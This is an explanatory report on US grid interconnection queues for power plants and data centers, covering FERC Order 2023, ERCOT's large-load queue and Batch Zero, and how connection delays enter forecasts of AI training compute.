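# Grid interconnection queues as a limit on AI data center construction

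## How power plants get connected to the US grid, and how long they wait

Interconnection is the process of connecting a new power plant, or a new large user of electricity, to the grid, from the first request to a working connection. It is slow in the United States, and the delay now often comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because the data centers that train and run AI models need as much power as cities. The campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, will draw up to 1.2 gigawatts, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

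A data center can be delayed because it is waiting for its own grid connection in the large-load queue, which is for big electricity users, or because the power plants meant to supply it are still waiting in the generator queue. The two queues have different rules and different data, and people who argue about AI often confuse them. The "five-year wait" is for power plants. The 143.5 GW of data centers that had asked to connect in Texas by October 2025 is demand, not supply.

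Delays in connecting power plants make power scarce across a whole region, but seldom hold up a particular data center. In PJM, the grid that stretches from New Jersey to Chicago, electricity suppliers pay plants at auction to be available when demand is high. Works in Progress reports that these payments rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, and that in 2025 PJM could not buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand.

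### From request to operation

PJM is a grid operator, which means it runs a regional grid and studies requests to connect to it. The US has seven grid operators, including MISO from the Midwest down to Louisiana, SPP on the Great Plains, CAISO in California and ERCOT in Texas. Elsewhere, mainly in the Southeast and the West, utilities do the same work. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets the rules for most of these operators and utilities, but not for ERCOT.

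A developer files a request and takes a place in the queue. The grid operator then runs an impact study. Its engineers add the plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines or transformers that would overload. The study lists the upgrades needed to prevent the overloads and estimates their cost. The developer then decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. Next, a facility study determines how to physically connect the plant and what the connection will cost. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement, the contract that fixes the terms and costs. The utility then builds the upgrades, the developer finishes the plant, and the plant begins operating.

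After signing an interconnection agreement, a plant may still wait years to start operating. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) found that the median time from agreement to operation was 35 months for plants finished in 2024, up from 11 months for those finished in 2007. Dates were available for only 1,161 plants, and long delays in California raise the recent figures. Those delays come mostly from permits, contracts to sell the power and unfinished transmission lines. These are outside the connection process, so faster interconnection studies would not resolve them.

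### Restudies and clusters

For two decades, most grid operators studied requests one at a time, in order of arrival. *Advanced Energy United v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., traces the method to a 2003 FERC order. A developer put down a modest refundable deposit, and the operator only had to make "reasonable efforts" to finish on time. The method suited a time when there were only a few large plants a year. But each study assumes that the plants ahead in line, and their upgrades, will get built, so when one drops out, the operator may have to redo every study behind it.

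*Tenaska Clear Creek Wind, LLC v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Childs, 2024) describes how restudies changed the upgrade costs charged to a 242 MW wind farm in Missouri. The farm was connecting to a local cooperative's grid, but its power would also affect the neighboring Southwest Power Pool (SPP), so SPP ran its own study. In April 2019, SPP estimated the farm's share of upgrades at $33.5 million. The developer believed the studies were ending and started to build. That November, when it had put up 50 of its 111 turbines and committed $266 million, it learned that SPP would restudy the project because several others ahead of it had withdrawn. A year later, the new estimate was $763 million. SPP cut this to $107 million within weeks and to $99 million by March 2021, about three times the original estimate. The developer accepted a lower grade of connection to avoid bankruptcy,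 and the court rejected its appeal.

Withdrawals were only part of the cause, as SPP had also left 4.5 GW of earlier requests out of its first model. SPP was already studying requests in batches, so batching does not eliminate restudies. It does make them less disruptive, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a line can carry another 300 MW, and four 200 MW plants apply to connect. A $120 million upgrade would add 600 MW of capacity. If the grid operator studies the plants one at a time, the first fits and pays nothing. The second would overload the line, so it is charged the full $120 million, while the third and fourth can use the added capacity without paying for it. The second plant cannot afford the upgrade and withdraws. The operator then restudies the third plant, which is now charged the $120 million and may withdraw too.

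A cluster study evaluates the four plants together. Their combined 800 MW requires the line upgrade, and each plant accounts for a quarter of that need, so each pays $30 million. If one leaves, the other three still need the upgrade and pay $40 million each. The increase is a burden, but no plant's bill suddenly goes from zero to $120 million.

### FERC Order 2023

In July 2023, FERC issued Order 2023, which made cluster studies mandatory for the grids it regulates and replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". Previously, a request cost so little that a developer who didn't know where connection would be cheap could file for several sites and use the studies to find out. Most of the order's other provisions are meant to discourage this.

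One change is that a developer must show rights to 90% of the site when applying and to all of it by the facility study, according to FERC's summary of the order. A developer filing five speculative requests must therefore lease or buy land for each one. The order also raised deposits. The study deposit listed in JD Supra's *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023* reaches a maximum of $250,000 for plants of 200 MW or more, a small fraction of what such a plant costs. The "commercial readiness" deposits are a greater burden. Developers post one at the start of each study, and at later stages the amount becomes a rising percentage of the plant's upgrade bill.

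Withdrawal now carries a penalty too, if it materially changes the cost or timing of other projects, and the penalty grows with each stage. In an example FERC gave, one late withdrawal would shift $9 million in costs onto other developers even after they had received their share of the penalty. A developer can withdraw during the facility study without penalty only if its upgrade costs have more than doubled since the last cluster study. Clean-energy companies objected that this threshold makes cost certainty meaningless, and proposed 50% instead. The D.C. Circuit upheld the entire order, including FERC's threshold, on July 31, 2026.

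Grid operators also face penalties. They have 150 days to complete a cluster study and must pay the waiting developers if they take longer. Of the 2,179 studies completed in 2022, 68% were late. The penalties affect speculation indirectly, because long and unpredictable waits give developers a reason to file before they have a customer or a firm plan, and those early filings lengthen the wait. Operators protested that developers and neighboring grids cause many of the delays, and in response FERC capped the penalties and allowed operators to appeal them.

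### Firm service and the Texas rule

Many grid upgrades are meant to let a plant deliver its power even when lines are crowded. This is called firm service, and the grid operator commits to providing it at all hours, including those of peak demand. Energy-only service lets a plant send out power only when the lines have room. Rand and colleagues found that developers had requested studies of firm service for 84% of the queued capacity outside Texas. They want firm service because only plants that have it are paid for being available at peak.

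ERCOT has no such payments. Under its "connect and manage" approach, it connects a plant without first requiring upgrades to the wider network, then orders the plant to cut its output when lines are full. Since 2010, Texas plants have taken about 23 months on average to get from request to agreement. Elsewhere the average is 36 months for firm service and 35 for energy-only, so choosing energy-only service saves almost no time. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*, a fact sheet for a bill that would spread the Texas approach, blames grid operators for subjecting energy-only plants to much the same studies and upgrade charges as firm ones.

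According to the fact sheet, Texas also added about 43 GW of plants between 2020 and 2024, while PJM, which is twice the size, added 18 GW. The connection rule explains only part of that gap, because Texas also lets power prices rise much higher during shortages, which attracts builders. The rule also has a drawback for data centers, because a plant that must cut its output when lines are full may be unavailable when the grid is short of power.

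### The Berkeley Lab figures

Nearly every national number about the generator queue comes from *Queued Up*, an annual count by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. The July 2026 edition includes data through the end of 2025. It covers the seven grid operators and 50 other areas, which together have about 98% of US generating capacity, according to the American Public Power Association, a utility trade group. The series counts only plants that connect to the high-voltage transmission grid, so it excludes gas turbines that a data center installs behind its own meter.

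The queue peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Since then its make-up has changed as much as its size:

| Capacity in the queue (GW) | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plants and storage | 2,290 | 2,061 | −10% |
| Solar | 956 | 773 | −19% |
| Storage | 890 | 749 | −16% |
| Wind | 271 | 220 | −19% |
| Natural gas | 136 | 253 | +86% |
| With a draft or signed agreement | 408 | 536 | +31% |

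By the end of 2025, 13% of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75%. They withdrew more than 40% even of the requests that had a signed agreement. In 2025 the median wait was well over three years from request to agreement and more than five years from request to operation.

These figures are based on incomplete records. In the previous edition, the laboratory lacked withdrawal dates for about half of all withdrawn requests and had agreement dates for only 15% of the PJM projects with agreements. Projects in Texas, where studies are quick, made up 57% of the 2024 sample for time to agreement.

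Other counts differ from the laboratory's, sometimes by a lot. *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025* (Zhang and Talley, 2026) puts the growth of gas in 2025 at 39%. It was written for Interconnection.fyi, the firm that collects the laboratory's data. Both counts end the year near 255 GW of gas, but Zhang and Talley start from 183 GW and the laboratory starts from 136 GW. The year-end level is therefore safer to quote than the growth rate.

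### Reading the figures

The queue holds 2,061 GW of capacity, more than the entire US fleet, which stood at about 1,320 GW at the end of 2024. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, an analysis for the data company S&P Global, warns that queues are "not a construction forecast". At a completion rate of 13%, only about 270 GW of the queued capacity would be built.

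That estimate is also rough, because the 13% counts every request filed in those years, including those withdrawn within months, while many requests in today's queue have already passed a study or two. Signed agreements give a better estimate. Of the capacity with agreements signed between 2000 and 2021, 42% was operating by the end of 2024 and another 14% was still in progress. At the same 42% rate, the 536 GW that now has a draft or signed agreement would yield about 225 GW, plus whatever gets built from the rest of the queue. Both methods give a few hundred gigawatts spread over years, much of it solar, which doesn't run at night, and batteries, which store power but don't generate it. Zhang and Talley counted at least 50 GW entering operation in 2025. The queue contains 253 GW of gas, but developers planned to bring only 6.3 GW of new gas plants online in 2026, according to the EIA, the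 government's energy statistics agency.

The 2025 median wait is also misleading because it covers only plants that started up that year, most of which joined the queue in 2019 or 2020. It excludes projects that withdrew or are still waiting, and a developer who applies now will go through a different process. Plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). But a plant that started up in early 2026 after 4.8 years applied in 2021, two years before Order 2023 existed, so the order could have shortened only the later part of its wait. The drop may also simply reflect which regions and technologies happened to finish in those six months.

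The timetable of a cluster now under study is a better guide for new applicants. SPP planned to close its 2024 window for requests in March 2025. Of the 391 projects in that cluster, 129 remain, according to Interconnection.fyi's *SPP Cluster* listing. The second round of results is due on December 8, 2026, a restudy may follow in January, and agreements should begin in May 2027, a little over two years after the window closed. Adding the recent median of 35 months from agreement to operation brings the total to about five years. The familiar five-year figure, which the research group Epoch AI uses in its work on AI and power, may therefore be about right for new plants too, with construction and permits accounting for more of the wait than studies.

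PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 and later told developers who had filed in 2022 and 2023 to reapply by April 2026. Statistics that measure their waits from the new application will leave out up to four years.

### Why the queue has shrunk

The queue fell by a fifth in the two years after its peak, according to Berkeley Lab, but the regional figures in Wilson do not clearly show that Order 2023 caused the drop. Between 2023 and June 2026, queues shrank in two regions subject to the order, from 363 GW to 182 GW in California and from 424 GW to 31 GW in PJM, but grew in two others, by 12% in MISO and 31% in SPP. The queue in Texas, where the order does not apply, grew from 245 GW to 421 GW.

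PJM's queue shrank the most, but much of the drop comes from how projects are counted. PJM began moving to cluster studies under a plan that FERC approved in 2022, before Order 2023, and while it was closed to new requests, nothing replaced the ones that left. It reopened for the first cycle of the new process, with applications due by April 27, 2026, and in May it removed 353 old projects, totaling 43 GW, whose developers had not reapplied. The 31 GW counted in June excludes the 715 projects, totaling more than 200 GW, that qualified for that first cycle. In August, Interconnection.fyi counted about 107 GW of gas among the new requests from a single two-week period.

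Mid-2026 totals were therefore taken when PJM's queue was almost empty. The totals also vary by source. Interconnection.fyi gives 1,919 GW for the end of June, while S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables’ Share Declines* (2026) gives 1,740 GW for the same month. The S&P Global figure is a third lower than Berkeley Lab's 2,600 GW, but part of that fall is due to the change of source.

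Order 2023 treats gas plants and solar farms alike, so it cannot explain why solar, wind and storage shrank in 2025 while gas nearly doubled. S&P Global attributes the split to demand from data centers and to a July 2025 law that brought forward the end of federal tax credits for wind and solar power.

The timing of withdrawals is better evidence that the order is working. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months for 2025 and 40 for 2024. The deposits and penalties were meant to produce earlier exits, though the removal of very old requests had raised the 2024 and 2025 figures. Capacity with agreements also rose from 408 GW to 536 GW, which is encouraging. That increase is more meaningful than the rise in its share of the queue, because the share rises automatically when the total shrinks. It is still uncertain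 how much of the increase is due to the order, since Texas, which is exempt, was among the regions that signed a record amount in 2025.

The consultancies Brattle and Grid Strategies reviewed the grid operators' progress for Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy trade association, and rated it from "promising" down to "incremental". Their review, presented in *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026), found that many projects still withdraw and that projects are still delayed after signing interconnection agreements, with little public information about why. Berkeley Lab's researchers think it is too early to judge the order's full effect. The projects in PJM's first new cycle applied only this year, and few are likely to be running before 2030.

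## How data centers apply for grid power, and how many requests are real

A data center developer applies for power from the utility that owns the nearby transmission lines. The utility studies whether the lines can carry the new demand and lists any upgrades they would need. If the developer goes ahead, it signs a service agreement that sets how much power it may draw, from what date and on what terms. State regulators oversee those terms, and grid operators have a say that varies by region.

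There is no national dataset of large loads to match *Queued Up* because data centers apply to many different utilities under different state rules, and their plans are often confidential. Power plants go through a broadly similar process in most of the country under FERC's rules, and grid operators post lists of them. Even ERCOT may publish its large-load queue only as total megawatts, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial archive of ERCOT's slides. So there is no national completion rate or median wait for data centers. A forecaster who cites one probably took it from data on power plants or a single region.

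Texas is the most useful region to look at closely, because ERCOT has published totals since 2022 and its queue is enormous.

### How a request moves through the Texas system

ERCOT defines a large load as a single site with a peak demand of at least 75 MW. Each Texas utility handled such requests on its own until March 2022, when ERCOT added a central review. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) explains how that review works under rules in force since December 15, 2025.

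The developer gives the utility the data center's peak demand, a preferred start date and a schedule for reaching full power in steps. The utility and ERCOT agree on the scope of the study, which the utility carries out. Its engineers check whether lines would be overloaded, as they would for a power plant, and whether the grid would stay stable after a fault. Data centers make the stability check harder because their electronics tend to disconnect when the voltage dips, and a grid that suddenly loses a gigawatt of demand can become unstable.

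ERCOT reviews the study and confirms how much load the grid can serve by the requested date. If the full amount depends on a new line, the developer may have to start with less power until the line is built. After ERCOT approves the study, the developer has 180 days to sign its agreements, put up money for the connection and tell the utility to start building. ERCOT can cancel a project that misses this deadline. When the site is ready, ERCOT makes final checks and grants "approval to energize", which is permission to switch on.

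Restudies are also a problem for data center requests. Once a data center has completed its study, signed its agreements and posted financial security, the utility must include it in the studies of neighboring projects. If that happens while a neighbor's study is under way, the utility may have to redo that study. Many requests are for 1 GW or more, so adding or leaving out one project can change the results for all the others nearby.

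### Why the queue grew so fast

By June 2026 ERCOT was tracking about 474 GW of large-load requests, about 90% of it for data centers, according to *ERCOT Update*, its chief executive's presentation to the Texas Senate (Vegas, 2026). ERCOT's record peak demand is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

| Date | ERCOT large-load queue (GW) |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 |
| End of 2024 | 63 |
| November 2025 | 226 |
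| March 2026 | 410 |
| May 2026 | 438 |
| June 2026 | 474 |

The 2022 figure comes from lli-radar and the 2024 figure from Clean Power Press (2026), a minor trade site. The November 2025 figure comes from Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and the March total from ERCOT (2026). ERCOT announced the 438 GW figure on June 18, but it matches a count from May 20. News reports repeated the 474 GW figure in August, but it is a June count.

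Part of the growth may come from a rule change. ERCOT's earlier process covered only loads due to connect within two years, and the December 2025 rules removed that limit. As of mid-March 2026, ERCOT had recently received 137 new requests totaling about 140 GW, some of it not needed until 2036.

Duplicate requests also inflate the total. According to *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (Cobler, 2026), a developer can join the queue by filling in little more than an information form. A company that needs one campus can therefore apply in several places and build where it gets the earliest date, as power plant developers did before Order 2023. Clean Power Press describes one campus with parallel requests at several substations. If a company wants a single 500 MW data center and files at three sites, it adds 1,500 MW to the queue, and utilities carry out three studies,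 at least two of them for data centers that won't be built.

The wasted studies slow down everyone else. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that 225 new requests arrived in a process designed for 40 to 50 projects. The same requests are also used to forecast demand. ERCOT's forecast put peak demand in 2032 at about 368 GW, more than four times the record peak, and ERCOT says the forecast is wrong. Planners therefore have no reliable number to build for. Customers could pay for lines that nobody uses if planners build for the full forecast, but the state could run short of power if they discount it too heavily.

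### Discounting the total

Outsiders cannot count the duplicates because ERCOT publishes only totals, but they can see how far the requests have progressed. In June, an ERCOT vice president told its board that more than 300 GW of the 438 GW had no study submitted, and that ERCOT often had only minimal information about these projects, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. That category also includes capacity that ERCOT studied and could not approve.

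The fuller breakdown below uses two other ERCOT reports from 2026. Its first three rows come from Vegas, and the last two from ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026).

| Stage | Capacity (GW) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | about 498 | July 2026 |
| Has a qualifying study and a technical model | about 205 | July 2026 |
| Of that, provisionally has its capacity preserved from earlier studies | 65 | July 2026 |
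| Approved to energize | 9.0 | March 2026 |
| Operating | 3.9 | March 2026 |

The operating figure adds up each site's highest demand in a single month. In November 2025 ERCOT gave a larger figure, 5.3 GW, because it counted each site's highest demand at any time. Both figures are below the approved 9.0 GW, partly because data centers fill up in stages.

The share of requested capacity already operating is a poor measure of how many requests are real, because it falls whenever new requests arrive. In March 2026, operating sites made up 0.9% of the 410 GW queue, but that doesn't mean the other 99% of requests were fake. Without the 140 GW that had just arrived, the share would have been 1.4%, with the same data centers running. At least 435 GW of the July total joined after the end of 2024, and few such large projects could have been finished by now even if every developer were serious. When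 the queue stood at just over 200 GW, Henry (2026) noted in *Large Load Update* that most projects aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028.

A fairer test is to compare today's approved and operating sites with the queue of a few years ago. The 9.0 GW with approval to energize equals 24% of the 38 GW that was waiting in September 2022, and the 3.9 GW in operation equals 10%. Some of those sites applied after 2022, so the true shares for the 2022 queue are probably lower. That queue also included cryptocurrency mines, whose plans can change with the price of bitcoin, so these rates are a weak guide to what AI companies will build.

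For a forecast that reaches only to 2027, requests near the end of the approval process are more informative than the total requested. In August 2026, 17 large loads had passed every step except approval to energize, according to Utility Dive (2026). They would draw 6.6 GW at full power, but would take about five years to reach it. Together with the capacity already approved in March, they total roughly 16 GW, much of which will not be in use by 2027. These figures exclude sites that never connect to the grid.

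### Batch Zero

On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) approved a new process in which ERCOT will study large loads in groups, much as other grid operators study power plants in cluster studies. ERCOT calls the first group "Batch Zero". According to ERCOT (2026), no other US grid operator has studied and allocated capacity to large loads in this way.

Only sites of 75 MW or more take part. To enter, a project needed an existing study and a computer model of its electrical behavior by July 10, and had to submit the rest of its paperwork by July 24. ERCOT will also check a sample of developers for evidence that they mean to build, such as land agreements, equipment orders and contracts with the companies that will use the site. Of the 688 projects in ERCOT's July count, 315 had no qualifying study and another 47 had no model. Those 362 projects have to wait for the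 next batch, which opens for applications in summer 2027.

ERCOT sorts the eligible projects into two classes. "Base load" projects have mostly finished their studies and keep the capacity allocated in those studies. "Studied load" projects compete for the remaining capacity and must have financial security of $50,000 per megawatt in place, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. This requirement should make it much less attractive to apply at three sites in order to build at one.

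The study will set how much power each project gets each year from 2028 to 2032. A developer that asked for 1 GW might get 300 MW in 2028 and the rest in 2031, when a new line is ready, or it might get nothing until a later batch. The developer then decides whether to commit, which requires posting further security and proving that it controls the site. ERCOT also offers faster routes for data centers that bring their own power plants or accept reduced power when local lines are full.

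Partial allocations matter for AI forecasts because a campus can open on time with less power than advertised. A "1 GW data center" may have only a third of that power, and so a third of the computing, for several years.

### The Texas audit

On August 3, six weeks after the PUCT's vote, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that developers had to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on nearby communities or risk losing access to the grid. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day. ERCOT (2026) told the PUCT that it had also stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to energize.

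ERCOT therefore missed its August 7 deadline for telling developers which class they were in. The PUCT moved the date to August 31, according to Octus, a financial news service. ERCOT sent out conditional classifications on September 3, according to *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts. Developers who do not answer the audit's questions or fail its checks will lose their place in the batch, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

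Published accounts give several dates for the "final" result of all this, because they refer to different documents:

| Step | Original date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of projects | August 7, 2026 | Conditional since September 3 |
| Audit report to the PUCT | None | Planned for December 10, 2026 |
| Study results and power allocations | April 9, 2027 | Late, with no new date announced in August |
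| Developers' deadline to commit | June 2027 | Depends on the study |
| Final transmission plan | Fall 2027 | Depends on the study |

An ERCOT official told the PUCT in August that the study would not be done by April 9, 2027, Utility Dive reported. In the first week, before anyone knew how long the pause would last, the research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 6.6 GW from the 17 projects that were ready to switch on is a better measure of what the pause held up in 2026. The 49.8 GW figure is closer to what could be delayed in later years if the study stays late.

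Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa. By November 16, the state's environmental agency had resumed issuing the data center permits that Abbott stopped in September, according to Mesa's *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026). Those permits cover air pollution and construction runoff, so their return does not mean that ERCOT is approving connections again. ERCOT had tied the return of those approvals to the audit. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) describes the audit as complete, but Mesa says only that ERCOT had finished one part of it, gathering information about effects on communities.

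The December 10 report may not end the uncertainty either. Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium after taking office in January, according to Focal News, and the legislature also meets in 2027. For now, the dates in the table are best read as the earliest possible.

### The federal proposal

Outside Texas, the federal government has been trying to speed up connections. On October 23, 2025, the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for loads above 20 MW that connect to the interstate transmission system. According to FERC, the Secretary asked whether data centers that agree to cut their power use should get a faster study, perhaps within 60 days. The Secretary also asked whether large loads should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, and whether they should get that money back over time.

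The proposal reopened an old dispute over federal and state authority. Federal law gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and leaves retail sales to the states, and a data center that buys from a utility is a retail customer. Supporters of a federal rule argue that a site connected directly to high-voltage lines uses interstate transmission, so FERC can set the terms of the connection. Opponents say that connecting a retail customer has always been part of serving it, so the states regulate it.

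Much of the dispute is about money, since whoever sets the terms also influences who pays. If a data center pays for its own upgrades, other customers don't have to cover them, even if it closes early or never opens. If it is repaid through transmission rates, those customers bear more of the cost. The argument for sharing the cost is that a new line often helps other users too, but this argument is weaker when the line exists only because one company wanted a gigawatt at a particular site.

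### Data centers beside power plants

Some developers want to avoid the wait by building next to a power plant and taking its output directly, an arrangement called co-location. This saves on new power lines, but it can leave other customers short of power because a plant that used to supply the region now supplies one customer. The data center may still rely on the grid when the plant breaks down, which raises the question of how much it should pay for that backup.

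In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules on such questions were not clear enough and ordered PJM to write new ones. PJM must offer services that let a co-located data center reserve only as much grid power as it expects to need, or accept power that PJM can interrupt. A 1 GW data center beside a 1 GW plant could then reserve, say, 200 MW of firm service and shut down most of its computers if the plant failed. PJM would have to plan for only 200 MW.

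Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires a data center that wants to share a connection with an existing power plant to get a review by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, and approval from the Public Utility Commission of Texas. The requirement is meant to keep the plant available to the rest of the grid in emergencies. Plants built since September 2025 are exempt, so the law favors developers who add supply over those who take over a plant that others already depend on.

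### Six orders in place of one rule

FERC's commissioners responded unanimously to the Energy Secretary's proposal on June 18, 2026, the same day that Texas approved Batch Zero. They sent separate orders to the six grid operators outside Texas instead of issuing a national rule, and gave each operator 60 days to justify its rules for large loads or propose better ones, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*, an update from the body that oversees grid reliability in the ERCOT region.

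FERC probably chose separate orders partly for speed. The Energy Secretary's document was only a preliminary step, so a national rule would have required a formal proposal and another round of comments, while the 60-day deadline fell in mid-August. Separate orders also suit the differences between regions, since PJM has many co-located projects and others have few. And FERC could press the operators, whose rules it already regulates, without first settling how far its authority over retail customers extends.

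The results will be uneven, though, because each operator's answer leads to its own case, with its own objections and possibly its own appeal. The orders also don't cover the utilities in the Southeast and much of the West that have no grid operator, so they don't directly help a data center in Georgia.

FERC's rules for connecting to the grid also do not apply in most of Texas. ERCOT's grid lies entirely within the state and has only limited links to its neighbors, so its transmission generally falls outside the interstate commerce that FERC regulates. FERC still has authority over reliability standards there, and over the edges of the state that belong to other grids. But the PUCT and the state legislature set the rules for connecting to ERCOT, including those for the 474 GW in its queue.

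## How a connection delay enters a forecast of AI computing power

Forecasters measure the size of an AI training run in FLOP. A training run is the calculation that produces a model from data, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a recent leading model takes about 1e26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about 400 million years, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

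The power a training run needs depends on its total FLOP, how long it lasts and how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy. Halving the duration doubles the power if the other two stay the same. A forecaster can start from an expected amount of computing and work out how many gigawatts it needs, or start from the gigawatts likely to be available and work out how much computing they allow. A connection delay affects only the second calculation, and several well-known forecasts use only the first.

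### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

Epoch AI did both calculations in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024. The computing used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and the researchers asked whether power, chips and data would allow that growth to continue. Their estimates reflect what looked feasible at the time.

The forecast starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts, or 1,700 watts including its share of the power for networking, other processors and cooling, so the whole cluster needed about 27 MW.

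At fourfold growth a year, the largest run in 2030 would take 2e29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Llama. Its power would grow much less, for three reasons:

- Chips had been getting 28% more efficient each year, which would make them about 4 times as efficient by 2030.
- Developers were moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but need about half the power.
- Runs had been getting 20% longer each year, so a run in 2030 would last about 3 times as long and spread its energy use over more days.

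Together, these savings cut the power needed by a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives roughly 200, and 200 times 27 MW is a little under 6 GW, which the researchers rounded up to 6. The saving from longer runs is the least certain. The estimate assumes a run of about seven months, roughly three times Llama's 72 days. If training runs still lasted 72 days in 2030, the same amount of computation would need about 17 GW.

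The researchers expected a single campus to get between 1 and 5 GW of power by 2030. The low end was close to Amazon's existing contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end came from reports of a campus that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to build. A 5 GW campus could complete the 2e29 FLOP run in a little over 300 days.

A company could get more power by linking data centers in several regions. The estimate for such a network goes as follows:

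| Step | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| US data center capacity in 2024 | 40 GW |
| Capacity in 2030, at 15% growth a year | 90 GW |
| Needed for uses other than AI | 60 GW |
| Left for AI | 30 GW |
| Share one company could put into one run | 26% |
| Power for the largest run | about 8 GW |

To get the 26%, the researchers assumed that the best-supplied company has a third of all AI capacity and devotes 80% of it to the largest run. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated that this run could get 2 to 45 GW. The range is wide mostly because the growth rate is uncertain and strongly affects how much capacity is left after 60 GW goes to other uses. The researchers thought growth of 10% to 30% a year was achievable. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, 10% growth leaves about 3 GW for the largest run and 30% growth leaves about 35 GW.

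The 80% now looks high. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, with experiments and abandoned models taking the rest. This yearly average doesn't disprove the assumption, because a company could still free its machines for a single run lasting a few months. But if a run got only a quarter of the company's capacity, the 8 GW would fall to about 2.5 GW. The company's share of the industry's computing could also rise, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the industry as a whole.

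Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power was likely to be the first limit developers hit. The next limit was chip production, which would allow a run of about 9e29 FLOP.

### What the queue does in the estimate

No step in the table includes a waiting time. The queue appears afterwards, where the researchers asked whether developers could get more power by paying for it. They saw time, rather than cost, as the obstacle. They expected power for a training run to cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030, but they cited average waits of five years to connect new power plants, about ten years to complete a transmission line and up to two years for delivery of a transformer. Because of these delays, they assumed that supply would not grow beyond what utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

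The queue is therefore a reason the forecast caps supply, but the queue's length is not an input. If the average wait fell from five years to three, the 8 GW figure would not change unless the utilities and analysts revised their forecasts. The estimate does not measure how much the queue limits AI.

The cap could be too high, because utilities may count speculative requests from data centers when they forecast demand. In Texas, a forecaster who capped supply at ERCOT's projected demand for 2032 would barely limit it. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) attributes a Washington State public power system's 1983 default on $2.25 billion of bonds to an inaccurate demand forecast. It recommends planning for several scenarios instead of one most likely future.

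The cap could also be too low, because a forecast based on utility plans may miss data centers that generate their own power. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* finds that slow grid connections are pushing US developers toward on-site gas plants, though many of these projects are at an early stage. In addition, most of the forecasts behind the cap estimated how much power data centers would want, and suppliers might have been able to provide more. The researchers acknowledged this and called their growth figure "arguably conservative".

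Later forecasts suggest that the cap was too low. A Goldman Sachs projection, one of the 2024 sources, had US data centers drawing an average of about 46 GW in 2030. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs (2026) forecast 66 GW for 2027. The newer figure probably refers to peak demand, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the revision is large. For AI alone, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* put US needs at 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The top of that range would reach the 2024 estimate's 30 GW about two years early. Ostrovsky gives 100 GW for 2030 if the trend continues.

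### Forecasts that leave the connection out

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, used past trends to project how much power AI training will need. According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the amount of computing used for training had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The forecast divides that growth by expected yearly gains of 33% to 52% in efficiency and 10% to 20% in the length of training runs. By this calculation, the power needed for the largest run grows 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. The low end is close to past growth of 2.2-fold a year.

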